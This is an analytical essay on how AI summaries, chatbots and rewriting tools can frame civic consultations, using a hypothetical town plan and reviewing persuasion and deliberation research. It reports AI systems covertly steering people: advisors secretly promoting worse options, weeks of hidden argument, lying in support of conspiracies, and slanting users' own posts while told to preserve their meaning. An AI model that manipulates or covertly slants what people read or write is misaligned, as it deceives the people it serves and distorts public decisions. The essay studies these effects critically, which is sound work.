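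The benefit summaries made attitudes more favourable by d = 0.25, and the harm summaries made them less favourable by d = 0.27. If opinion had started at 50%, those shifts would move it to about 60% and 39% respectively. The harm summaries also affected what people intended to do (0.21) and which policies they supported (0.23), while the benefit summaries had no clear effect on either.

The summaries used only material from the search results, so the control group could have found every fact in them on the same page. The slant came entirely from selection and emphasis, and the opposing evidence was directly below the summary. This suggests that publishing the full documents beside an AI summary may not make its slant harmless. But participants may not have read much of the page. The median participant finished the study, questions included, in under five minutes, and nobody could click through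 to a source. Someone with a shop in Bridge Street would probably read further.

Moving the harm summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.17. The increase for the benefit summary was 0.10, which could be due to chance. Position made no clear difference to intentions or policy support. These results broadly fit the finding that metaphors have more influence when they come early.

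The benefit summaries also had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic. The researchers asked about this only at the end, so the summary may have changed how much people felt they knew. People who generally trusted AI were also more affected on some measures. People trusted the summary about equally whether it emphasised benefits or harms.

### Can readers see the slant?

Readers could make allowances for a one-sided account if they noticed the slant. Khatiwada and colleagues tested whether they do with an article about the US disaster agency FEMA. They used GPT and Grok to rewrite it in four versions, pairing a neutral or highly emotional tone with balanced or one-sided content. The one-sided versions left out or played down the opposing view. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

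Readers rated how unbalanced the arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. The two balanced versions averaged 5.4, as did the two one-sided ones, and the original scored 5.3. They found all the versions about equally trustworthy.

One explanation is that readers can't notice the absence of an argument they have never heard. Another is that many participants weren't reading closely. They rated even the neutral, balanced version as both quite unbalanced and quite trustworthy, which is a strange combination. With 45 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.6 or larger between any two versions. It provides only weak evidence against relying on readers to spot omissions.

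Tone had a clearer effect on feelings. On a five-point scale, average disgust rose from 2.6 with the original to as much as 3.4 with the emotional rewrites, and average anxiety rose from 2.8 to as much as 3.5. So an emotional rewrite can upset people without making them more suspicious of it.

The researchers then told participants that an AI system had modified the article. According to the paper's abstract, this disclosure modestly improved trust, but the results section reports a small fall of about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale (d = 0.21). Another analysis in the paper found no reliable effect. Participants also saw the original article before giving their second ratings, so any drop might come from comparing the two texts rather than from the disclosure. These results don't support using a label such as "written with AI" to help residents correct for a slant. Even if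 the label lowered trust a little, it wouldn't show them which way to adjust.

### What even-handedness tests can miss

Some developers test their own models for political bias before releasing them. Anthropic published one such test in November 2025. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one to argue for a policy and another to argue against it. A second model judges whether the two answers show equal effort and quality. The test also measures whether answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses to help.

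OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier, with questions whose wording ranges from neutral to politically charged. A grading model checks the answers for several kinds of bias, such as covering one side more fully than the other or presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own.

These tests are useful because a chatbot that writes a fluent essay for one party and a weak one for the other shouldn't be explaining public policy. But a resident of Tarnbridge is more likely to ask one plain question, such as "What is the council planning for the town centre?", which has no opposite to pair it with.

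A model can also treat both sides equally while using the same analogy for both. Its answers for and against the closure could both rely on the artery analogy and still be equally long, polite and persuasive, so a grader would have no reason to mark either one down.

Most analogies aren't partisan either. A grader looking for left-wing or right-wing bias wouldn't flag "artery", or a choice between "210 spaces" and "50 spaces overall". If the grading model was trained on similar text and has the same habits of phrasing, it may be even less likely to flag the analogy. Reviewers of Alessa and colleagues' paper raised the same objection to its use of one language model to judge others.

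The biggest gap is that a habit of slanting shows up only across many answers. Suppose an AI narrator explains the plan to 100 residents. In 70 answers it compares the traffic to a blocked artery, which favors the plan. In 10 it calls the parking a lifeline that the council would cut, which counts against the plan, and in 20 it uses no analogy. Any one of these answers might pass as fair. But if each analogy shifts its reader by 0.11 standard deviations, the average for political metaphors, the average shift toward the plan is (0.70 − 0.10) × 0.11, or about 0.07. That would raise support from 50% to nearly 53%.

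Asking for the same explanation many times, the first step of the proposed test of analogies, would reveal a habit like this. The council or its supplier could also count which figures and people keep appearing. This would take little work, and nobody would have to decide what a perfectly neutral answer looks like.

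## Whether framing or facts do the persuading in AI conversations

Unlike a leaflet that opens with the artery analogy, a chatbot can reply when a Tarnbridge resident objects that the traffic moves perfectly well. It might cite a traffic count, tell a story about a child with asthma, or appeal to neighbourliness. If stories and moral appeals change people's minds in these exchanges, a council should mainly check how its AI narrator talks. If factual claims change more minds, it should check more closely which facts the narrator gives.

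Most of the relevant experiments used AI systems that were told to persuade. A civic chatbot has no such instructions and would presumably change people's views less, so the experiments are more useful for learning what persuades people than for predicting how much an AI narrator would persuade them.

### Eight strategies compared

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

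The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies. These included storytelling, moral reframing (arguing for a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening without judging). For another, the information strategy, they told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence.

Using information was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. No other strategy, including storytelling, beat the basic instruction by more than 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than it. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* similarly reports that, in election experiments, chatbots' facts and evidence about policy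 were more compelling than discussion of the candidates' personalities.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its margin of error runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the facts did the persuading.

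More claims also meant more errors. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when the newest version of GPT-4o had to use information to argue, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. A model that has to keep producing evidence seems to eventually run out of accurate evidence. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

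A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive. However, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring added much to a single generic message, so it is unclear whether councils should worry more about chatbots than about AI summaries. Perhaps a nine-minute conversation does better than 200 words mainly because it has room for more claims.

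About 40% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month, whereas the statistics about restaurants lost most of their effect overnight. But this doesn't show whether storytelling would have become as persuasive as information by then. Stories persist better in memory, so the ranking of the two could change over a six-week consultation.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Humans might still tell stories better than language models do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 typed conversations. The AI systems used the information strategy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

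The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, professional canvassers 6.9 points more, and the AI systems about 14 points more. The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters made 54% more factual claims afterwards, but they improved by only one point, which could be chance. Slowing the AI down did close the gap. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12,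 and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Besides changing the number of claims, that restriction made people enjoy the slower AI less and feel less understood by it. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far, which fits the idea that information matters most.

*Just the Facts* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from conversations in which AI systems argued against conspiracy theories. The AI was much less persuasive when researchers told it to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When they instead removed the instruction to persuade and let it offer relevant facts and counterarguments, belief in the conspiracy still fell by 11.6 points, not detectably less than with the standard version. This suggests that telling a council's chatbot to "just inform people" may not keep it from persuading them.

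In the same study, an instruction to be concise cut the number of claims by about a third, from 26 to 18, again with no detectable loss of persuasion. This is compatible with the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 analysis relates persuasion to the logarithm of that number, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. On that scale, going from 26 claims to 18 is about a third as big a change as going from 37 to 12, which reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The expected loss would be about 1.5 points, small enough to go undetected in the conspiracy experiment.

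Facts may do less to change people's actions than their attitudes. In a fundraising test, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. The AI, which had to explain what a donation would achieve, raised 21p more per person than a neutral chat, while canvassers raised about 7p more. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations packed with information had an advantage in changing attitudes but not in getting people to act. An AI narrator with many facts could therefore change what residents write in the survey without making them any more likely to fill it in.

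Five to ten months later, well after most consultations close, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had become undetectable.

The conversations described so far were typed. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people spoke aloud with an AI system, and every version of the system shifted their opinions, by up to about one point on a scale from −5 to 5. So speech doesn't prevent persuasion. But a spoken narrator can't deliver 300 words in a second, so it might lose some of the advantage that typed chatbots get from the volume of text they produce.

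### What "facts beat stories" leaves open

None of the experiments gave people the same facts in different frames, so they don't show that framing hardly matters in AI conversations. The instruction to use information changed how many facts the model gave, which ones, and how it presented them, all at once.

A chatbot could give either of two replies about the Tarnbridge plan, each with five accurate figures and no story. One covers traffic speeds, delivery times, queue lengths, bus delays and junction capacity. The other covers asthma admissions, exhaust levels, road injuries, noise and the number of children who walk to school. By Hackenburg and colleagues' method, each reply would contain five claims. Yet the first presents the closure as a matter of traffic flow and the second as a matter of health, and a resident might well reach a different view after each.

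Research on political metaphor draws a similar distinction, and found that changing the underlying idea had more effect than changing the words. An AI narrator can convey an underlying idea through its choice of facts alone. The persuasion experiments are, however, evidence against the fear that a chatbot's charm, moral appeals or touching anecdotes will persuade people who would have resisted a plain argument.

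### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in those experiments had agreed to a political conversation and could usually see that their partner was arguing for something. People may not notice a subtle frame, and they may encounter it many times. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

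Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. Those shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

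This is some of the best evidence for the view that a narrator's influence is real but limited. An argument should be more persuasive than a passing metaphor, so if weeks of covert argument had almost no effect, a passing metaphor in an everyday chat is unlikely to have much.

In the study, the chatbot could argue only when the topic arose, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If the covert arguments had been as powerful as the open conversation but had reached only about one person in ten, the average effect would have been much the same. So the result could mean that subtle influence is weak, or that people seldom encountered it. A consultation is different because anyone who asks the council's chatbot about the street plan encounters the council's account every time.

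The participants also started with a view that the chatbot could argue against. Many residents have no view on whether an 18-month trial is sensible, and they read the briefing just as they are forming one. They may fill in the survey minutes later, before any effect of the briefing has had time to fade. The comparison group used an ordinary chatbot, so the study could not measure the effect of any unprompted slant that both chatbots shared.

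Hidden influence can be strong when people are making a decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI advisor about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The advisors secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, and at least three-quarters of the people who used them still called them helpful.

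That experiment didn't test framing either, since its advisors were pushing particular options and few people have deep convictions about fitness trackers. A street closure probably falls between the two experiments, because residents know the streets well but may not have thought about the plan. To find out how much a subtle frame matters there, researchers would have to vary it in a real briefing and ask for opinions straight afterwards.

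### Deliberative polls as a standard

None of these effects is necessarily bad. A resident who learns about the 160 new parking spaces and drops an objection has changed their mind for a good reason. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sensible but difficult to apply to thousands of conversations.

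*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the opinion changes a chatbot produces with those from earlier deliberative polls on the same questions. Participants in these polls receive vetted briefing material, question competing experts and talk to citizens who disagree with them. The paper argues that people with opposing politics can accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind without first agreeing on the right answer. Moving people in similar directions to the polls counts in a chatbot's favour. A large difference is a reason to investigate, though not proof of manipulation.

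The study used 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on democratic reform, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and the rules for AI chatbots. A new sample of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic with the chatbot, which acted as a discussion partner rather than an advocate, and the rest talked about travel.

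About 44% of people who discussed the topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Across the proposals, the average changes were positively associated with the changes in the polls, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no sign of an association among people who talked about travel.

The six models in DeliberationBench had very similar effects. But in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found clear differences in persuasiveness, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The results may differ because DeliberationBench didn't ask its models to take a side. If so, a council's choice of model could matter less than the instructions it gives the model, although neither experiment tested a model explaining a local plan.

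The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the original polls, one benefit that the AI conversations didn't reproduce. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, which a fellow citizen with opposing views is less likely to do, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Were the polls framed too?

One objection is that somebody had to write the polls' briefings. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts curated the information and that nobody can do so from a "view from nowhere", but I think the problem goes further than they recognize.

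Take the pensions briefing from Tomorrow's Europe. If Barisione is right about it, its frame may have helped to cut opposition to a higher retirement age. A chatbot that used the same frame would probably move people the same way, and the benchmark would count that in its favour. A chatbot that gave more attention to people with physically demanding jobs might reduce opposition much less, and the benchmark would flag the difference. (Tomorrow's Europe isn't one of the four polls in DeliberationBench, so this is only an illustration.)

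Shared framing is also quite likely, because people who write briefings rely on the same kinds of reports and commentary that models learn from. When a model agrees with a poll, the model and the respondents may both have responded to the best arguments, or both may have inherited the usual way of talking about the subject. The correlation doesn't show which happened.

It can also miss a simple bias. Suppose a poll changed support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and a chatbot changed it by 0, +1 and +2. The correlation would be perfect, but the chatbot would have left support for every proposal one point higher than the poll did. A council would want to know about such a bias, given that AI summaries of hotel reviews made bad hotels sound better. The average changes would reveal it, so anyone using the benchmark should check them too.

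The standard still has some value despite this objection. Besides reading the briefing, a poll's participants can question experts and hear from people who see the issue differently, so they have chances to notice what the briefing left out. One slanted briefing also couldn't explain an association across four polls on different subjects, although the same Stanford laboratory ran them all. A match with the polls is better evidence of a model's neutrality than its developer's assurance.

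Organisers could test how much the objection matters by running the same poll with two briefings, each built around a different frame. If opinion moved the same way after both, the poll would be a fairly reliable standard for judging a chatbot's effect. If it didn't, it would be hard to fault any chatbot whose effect fell between the two results. This would be expensive, and Tarnbridge has no earlier poll about its six streets to compare with.

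### Choosing among true facts

One remedy might be to hold the AI narrator strictly to the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems allowed to lie could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting them.

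But this works because conspiracy theories are mostly false, so accurate facts tend to count against them. With a street closure, plenty of accurate facts support each side. A chatbot can tell people about cleaner air and say nothing about deliveries without breaking a rule about accuracy.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose a narrator makes 20 accurate claims about the plan, 14 for it and six against. If each claim moves opinion by 0.3 points in the direction it supports, the net shift is (14 − 6) × 0.3 = 2.4 points. With the spread of 20 points assumed earlier for Tarnbridge, that gives d = 0.12, about the same as the average effect of a political metaphor. Support would rise from 50% to nearly 55% without the narrator using any analogies, anecdotes or falsehoods. The real figure could easily be different, since the 0.3 comes from comparing whole strategies in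 one-sided conversations, and later claims probably add less than early ones.

Readers can't easily correct for this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong (r = 0.05). If people can't recognise false claims they are shown, they will hardly do better at noticing true ones that were left out. By Simon's definition, a narrator that gives only one side's true facts offers reasons that people can inspect, but they can't inspect the reasons it omits.

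The facts that come up also depend partly on what the resident asks. Ruth Amory would ask about loading bays and trade, and the parent of a child with asthma would ask about exhaust. Each could get a full and accurate answer and might leave more confident in the view they started with.

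## Whether discussion weakens a frame or spreads it

If Ruth Amory and the parent of a child with asthma sit at the same table in a public meeting after questioning the chatbot, one will bring up loading bays and the other exhaust. Each will hear about something the chatbot didn't emphasise to them, which may correct any slant in its answers.

Discussion could also reinforce a frame. Suppose everyone at the table has read the same summary on the council's website, which compared the town centre to a clogged artery. The shared comparison gives them an easy way to start talking, and they end up arguing about how best to clear the blockage without asking whether the comparison fits.

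Research on groups gives some support to this second prediction. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups tend to discuss what all their members already know and neglect what only one of them knows. This is partly because a fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose each of eight people has a 20% chance of mentioning any particular thing they know. The chance that somebody mentions the artery, which all eight have read about, is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. If only Ruth Amory knows that builders have to load cement at the door, the chance that it comes up is 20%, however good the point is.

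So a lot depends on what people know that the briefing didn't tell them.

### Mixed groups and groups that read the same thing

Druckman and Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read one of two versions of an article about a plan to reform American campaign finance. One presented the reform as a restriction on free speech, the other as a way to reduce the influence of special interests. Some participants gave their opinions straight away. Others first talked in small groups, either with people who had all read the same version or with a mixture of readers.

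People who talked to nobody leaned the way their article did, and so did people who talked only with others who had read the same article. In groups that mixed readers of both articles, the gap between the two sets of readers disappeared. Ten days later, the frames no longer had a detectable effect on anyone.

Discussion weakened the frame only when someone in the group had read something different. Among people who had read the same article, discussion neither weakened nor strengthened it, so "spreads" may be too strong a word.

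The result for mixed groups is also easy to overinterpret. When two frames cancel out and people end up in the middle, they may still not have thought about anything that both articles left out.

### Competing frames, and when people meet them

People can also meet a rival frame outside conversation. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman gave people different combinations of frames directly, on issues that included a proposal to limit urban growth. They first had other people rate how strong various frames were. Preserving open space, for example, was a strong frame in favour of the proposal, and the economic cost was a strong frame against it.

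When people encountered two strong frames on opposite sides, the effects roughly cancelled out. When they encountered a strong frame and an opposing weak one, the strong one prevailed, even when the weak one was repeated. This fits the small effects that Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis found where frames compete. So even if all eight people at a table repeat the artery comparison, one good point about cement might outweigh it, provided that Ruth Amory gets to make it. But "strong" here only means that people find a frame convincing, so an unfair comparison can be strong.

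The effect of opposing messages also depends on when people receive them. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments, one on the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, and the other on urban growth. Opposing messages again neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who evaluated the information carefully as it arrived had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

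That would reassure a council that publishes an AI summary two weeks before a public meeting, because the summary's effect on most people would have faded by then and the meeting would influence them more. But participants in these experiments had to read whatever the researchers gave them. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let some people choose their own information during a multi-session experiment on health care policy. Those people tended to stick with the first frame they saw and reject later ones.

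A resident questioning a chatbot seems closer to the second situation, because they choose what to ask next. If the first answer is about traffic flow, their next question may well be too. An assistant that people can use throughout a consultation, like the one in Wuppertal, could supply both the first frame they encounter and the latest one.

### When everyone has the same narrator

The mixed groups corrected the frame because Druckman and Nelson had handed out two different articles. A town normally gets this variety without anyone arranging it. One person reads the local paper, another gets a leaflet from the traders' association, and a third hears about the plan from a neighbour who hates it. The shared-narrator problem is that if most of them instead ask the same AI narrator, there may be nobody in the discussion who has heard anything else.

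One narrator used the artery analogy in 70 of 100 answers, called the parking a lifeline in 10 and used no analogy in 20. In a group of four residents who each got one of those answers, there is about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that nobody has seen the lifeline comparison. If human sources had instead given half the town the artery analogy and the other half the lifeline comparison, only one group in eight would have heard just one of them. If the council publishes a single AI summary and everyone relies on it, every group will have heard just one.

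This assumes that people know only what the narrator told them about the plan, which is plainly false in Ruth Amory's case. The problem is probably worse for issues like pension reform or climate adaptation, where few people have much other knowledge to compare with the briefing.

Whether discussion weakens a frame or spreads it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give some groups a single AI-written briefing and others a mix of AI-written briefings with different frames, then compare what the groups argue and conclude in discussion. No published experiment seems to have done this. Two papers from 2026 study the preparation that comes before a discussion. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) examines how a conversation between people is affected when a chatbot has first opposed them, agreed with them or given them a balanced view. According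 to the paper, the effect on how people later agree or disagree with each other remains unclear. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses an AI system whose instructions forbid it to argue for or against the policy or to try to make participants less extreme. Both papers concern a chatbot's effect on each person before the discussion, which is a separate question from whether it matters that everyone in the group used the same chatbot.

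The nearest evidence comes from two preregistered experiments in simulated social media environments, reported in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026). People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, with no systematic increase in toxicity, but engaged less with the threads. Their comments also became more similar in meaning to the summary, as the shared-narrator problem predicts, but the similarity measure doesn't show why. People may have adopted the summary's frame, or the summary may just have kept them on the subject.

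AI can also add variety to a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,786 people in groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot joined in at set intervals with arguments nobody had raised. This broadened the range of arguments, even when people knew the bot was an AI system.

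*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) points the same way. On a measure of how alike the human posts in a discussion were, the average fell from 0.40 without AI agents to 0.30 or 0.31 with them. The study had 221 participants but only nine threads, so a couple of unusual threads could account for much of the difference. (In the threads with no AI at all, 61% of participants thought that somebody was an AI. With AI agents present it was about 65%.)

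These results are consistent with Heseltine and colleagues' findings. A summary gives everyone the same starting point, whereas a bot that checks for missing arguments does roughly what the person with the other article did in the mixed groups.

AI might also help form mixed groups. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people could change groups after each round of an AI-assisted discussion, and about a third did. Groups that had exchanged more positively framed messages tended to become more mixed afterwards. The mixing came from people changing groups, since participants changed their own stance in only 6.4% of cases. This is an association, so the positively framed messages may not have caused the mixing.

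### Two mini-publics in Kirklees

Most of these discussions were short, online and between strangers. Spaiser and colleagues tried an AI assistant with residents of one area who were making proposals to their own council. On 2 and 9 April 2026, they held two mini-publics at a community centre in Ravensthorpe, Kirklees, the first with 14 participants and no AI, and the second with 15 participants and an assistant.

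The centre recruited people from a community that climate debates seldom reach. Of the 29 participants, 26 were women and 25 had a Pakistani background. Both groups had the same three-hour programme, starting with briefings on climate change and on what the council can and can't do. Each group then split up between three tables, each with a facilitator, to list concerns, think of solutions and write up proposals. In the second group, each table could ask the assistant questions at any of these stages. The assistant used Llama 3.3, an open model that was already old by then, and answered from scientific papers and national, regional and council documents.

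The group without the assistant wrote 24 proposals and the group with it wrote 18. Two of the council's climate change officers and a researcher at the University of Leeds scored every proposal from 0 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. These are the average scores for overall quality:

| Scorer | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 5.1 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 31% |
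| Second officer | 4.9 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 34% |
| Researcher | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 45% |

The headline 37% improvement is the average of the last column. The researcher's percentage is higher mainly because they gave everything lower marks, so it's clearer to say that the proposals gained about 1.7 points out of 10. All three scorers agreed on that gain, which is more impressive than the 37%.

Both groups produced proposals that scored 7, 8 or 9, but the group without the assistant also produced some that scored 1, 2 or 3, while the group with it produced hardly any. The assistant may have improved the weak ideas. But using it also slowed the discussion, so the group may have written up fewer of them. If the group without the assistant had also run short of time and dropped its six worst proposals, and these averaged 2 out of 10, the first officer's average for that group would have risen from 5.1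 to about 6.2. That would have closed about two-thirds of the gap between the groups.

Both groups covered the same range of topics, including energy, transport, flood defence, growing food and litter. This is weak evidence against the worry that one assistant makes everyone talk about the same things, because a frame can change without the topic changing. For example, two groups can both propose cycle lanes, one to cut emissions and the other to stop children being run over.

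The council's frame could also have got in more subtly, through the assistant's documents, which included the council's own reports and policies. Two of the three scorers were council officers, and a proposal that resembles existing council policy will tend to look feasible to the people who carry out that policy. For residents this may be an improvement, since they want the council to act on what they say, but some of what the council hears may be its own thinking. The third scorer, a researcher from outside the council, also preferred the second group's proposals, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

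### "I didn't even know"

Spaiser and colleagues published one exchange that shows how an AI's answer can enter a discussion. While participants at a table were listing their concerns, one of them suggested asking the AI how climate change affects Ravensthorpe. The facilitator typed in the question and read out the reply.

The reply first called Ravensthorpe "a suburb in Kirklees" and said it had no specific information about the place. It then listed risks for Kirklees as a whole, starting with flooding, then stormier winters, drought, wildfires and changes to growing seasons. A few sentences later it called Ravensthorpe "a rural area", and then a village whose closeness to the river Calder might increase the risk of flooding.

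One participant said "I didn't even know", and another added that it could get flooded. People at the table then began writing their concerns on sticky notes. They mentioned vegetation that couldn't grow in the heat, then crops, then the river flooding people's houses. Somebody also mentioned rats, which were not in the answer.

Nobody in the published extract pointed out that a suburb isn't a rural area. Participants may have noticed and not thought it worth mentioning, but the error could have mattered because it made crops and local ecosystems sound like special concerns for suburban residents. The mention of flooding is harder to judge. If participants didn't know about a flood risk near their homes, the assistant told them something useful, and it would be odd to call that a distortion. Flooding probably also came up in the other group, since both groups covered the same range of topics.

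(It is also one exchange, with cuts, which the researchers chose to show how people used the tool. It can't tell us how often this happened.)

It does illustrate the shared-narrator problem on a very small scale. Everyone at the table heard the same answer at the same moment. Only their own knowledge of Ravensthorpe could have corrected it, and they had just heard a list that seemed well informed but didn't include what they knew.

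### Confidence, and how far to trust the result

In surveys before and after the event, people rated how much they knew about climate change. The average rose in both groups, but in the group with the assistant, some people's ratings fell and the ratings became more alike. Spaiser and colleagues suggest that using the assistant may have made people less confident in their own understanding, and could lead them to devalue their lived experience. Hope for the Future, the charity that supplied the facilitators, had the same concern.

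I'd treat this only as a reason to look further. The survey asked about knowledge of climate change, and someone can learn that they know less about heat pumps than they thought without losing confidence in what they know about their own street. The discussions were all recorded, so researchers could check more directly by counting how often people brought up their own experience in discussions with the assistant and in those without it.

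Participants gave it 5.1 out of 6 for usefulness. Of the 15, 13 said it offered interesting ideas, and only one said some responses were misleading. They were no more satisfied with the event than the other group was. As with the metaphors and the rewritten news articles, participants' approval is a poor test of whether something influenced them.

The study's biggest weakness is that it had only one group of each kind. One talkative participant, a bad night's sleep or a local news story could make two groups differ by as much as these did. The group without AI also went first, so the facilitators had already run the programme once by the second event. The groups' membership differed a little too. All three men were in the first group, as were two of the three members of a local parks group, who probably knew more about climate change than most. Their knowledge should have helped the group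 without AI, which makes the result slightly more convincing.

The statistical tests don't account for any of this, because they treat the 42 proposals as if 42 unconnected people had written them. The proposals came from six tables, and people at the same table share ideas, a facilitator and a style of writing. For the first officer's scores, the gap between the groups was 3.44 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). If the proposals were spread evenly over the tables and scores from the same table had a correlation of 0.3, that ratio would fall to about 2.1. With only six tables, it would have to be about 2.8 to be statistically significant. The improvement may be real, but the study can't rule out that one room did better that morning for some other reason.

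A convincing version would need perhaps a dozen or more mini-publics, with the assistant assigned to some of them at random. That is a reasonable number at 15 people each, though the £60 vouchers would cost a lot more in total.

### Summaries of what other people have said

The discussion in an online consultation is often a long comment thread. Most people don't read it all, so an AI summary at the top can become the only version they see.

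*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of summary with 144 people. One gave the percentage of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other described the arguments in words. The percentages made people move further towards the majority view than reading the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and people who read them changed their opinions less.

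The second effect could arise from a sentence like "Some residents welcome the closure, while others fear for local shops", which is accurate whether the split is 50 to 50 or 90 to 10, and gives each side about the same number of words. A percentage would show the split among commenters, but the people who comment on a consultation are rarely typical of the town. If 80% of commenters oppose the closure but half the town supports it, the accurate figure of 80% would push readers towards a majority that doesn't exist in the town.

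The threads were simulated and the participants were all American, so the size of these effects could be quite different in a real consultation. Govers and colleagues also found that the summaries didn't affect people's willingness to take part, whereas Heseltine and colleagues found that engagement fell. People may say they would join in and then not do so.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, identified bias both in how an AI summarised posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and in which posts it chose to summarise. A council that checks its summary against only the comments the AI used would catch the first kind of bias but miss any bias in how those comments were chosen.

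### When AI rewrites people's own words

After reading the briefing and perhaps discussing it, a resident has to write a response. Many people now ask an AI system to tidy up what they write. If the tidying changes the argument, officials and anyone who reads the responses online will read something the resident didn't quite mean.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts or to write posts based on people's arguments. The posts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, nuclear energy and the minimum wage. The researchers instructed the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original. They then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared the original with the new version.

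The models moved opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. Gemma 3, the Google model examined most closely, pushed posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it pushed them towards "against". Models from different companies tended to have similar biases, perhaps because they were trained on much the same text. If so, residents using different chatbots would restore little of the variety that a single narrator removes.

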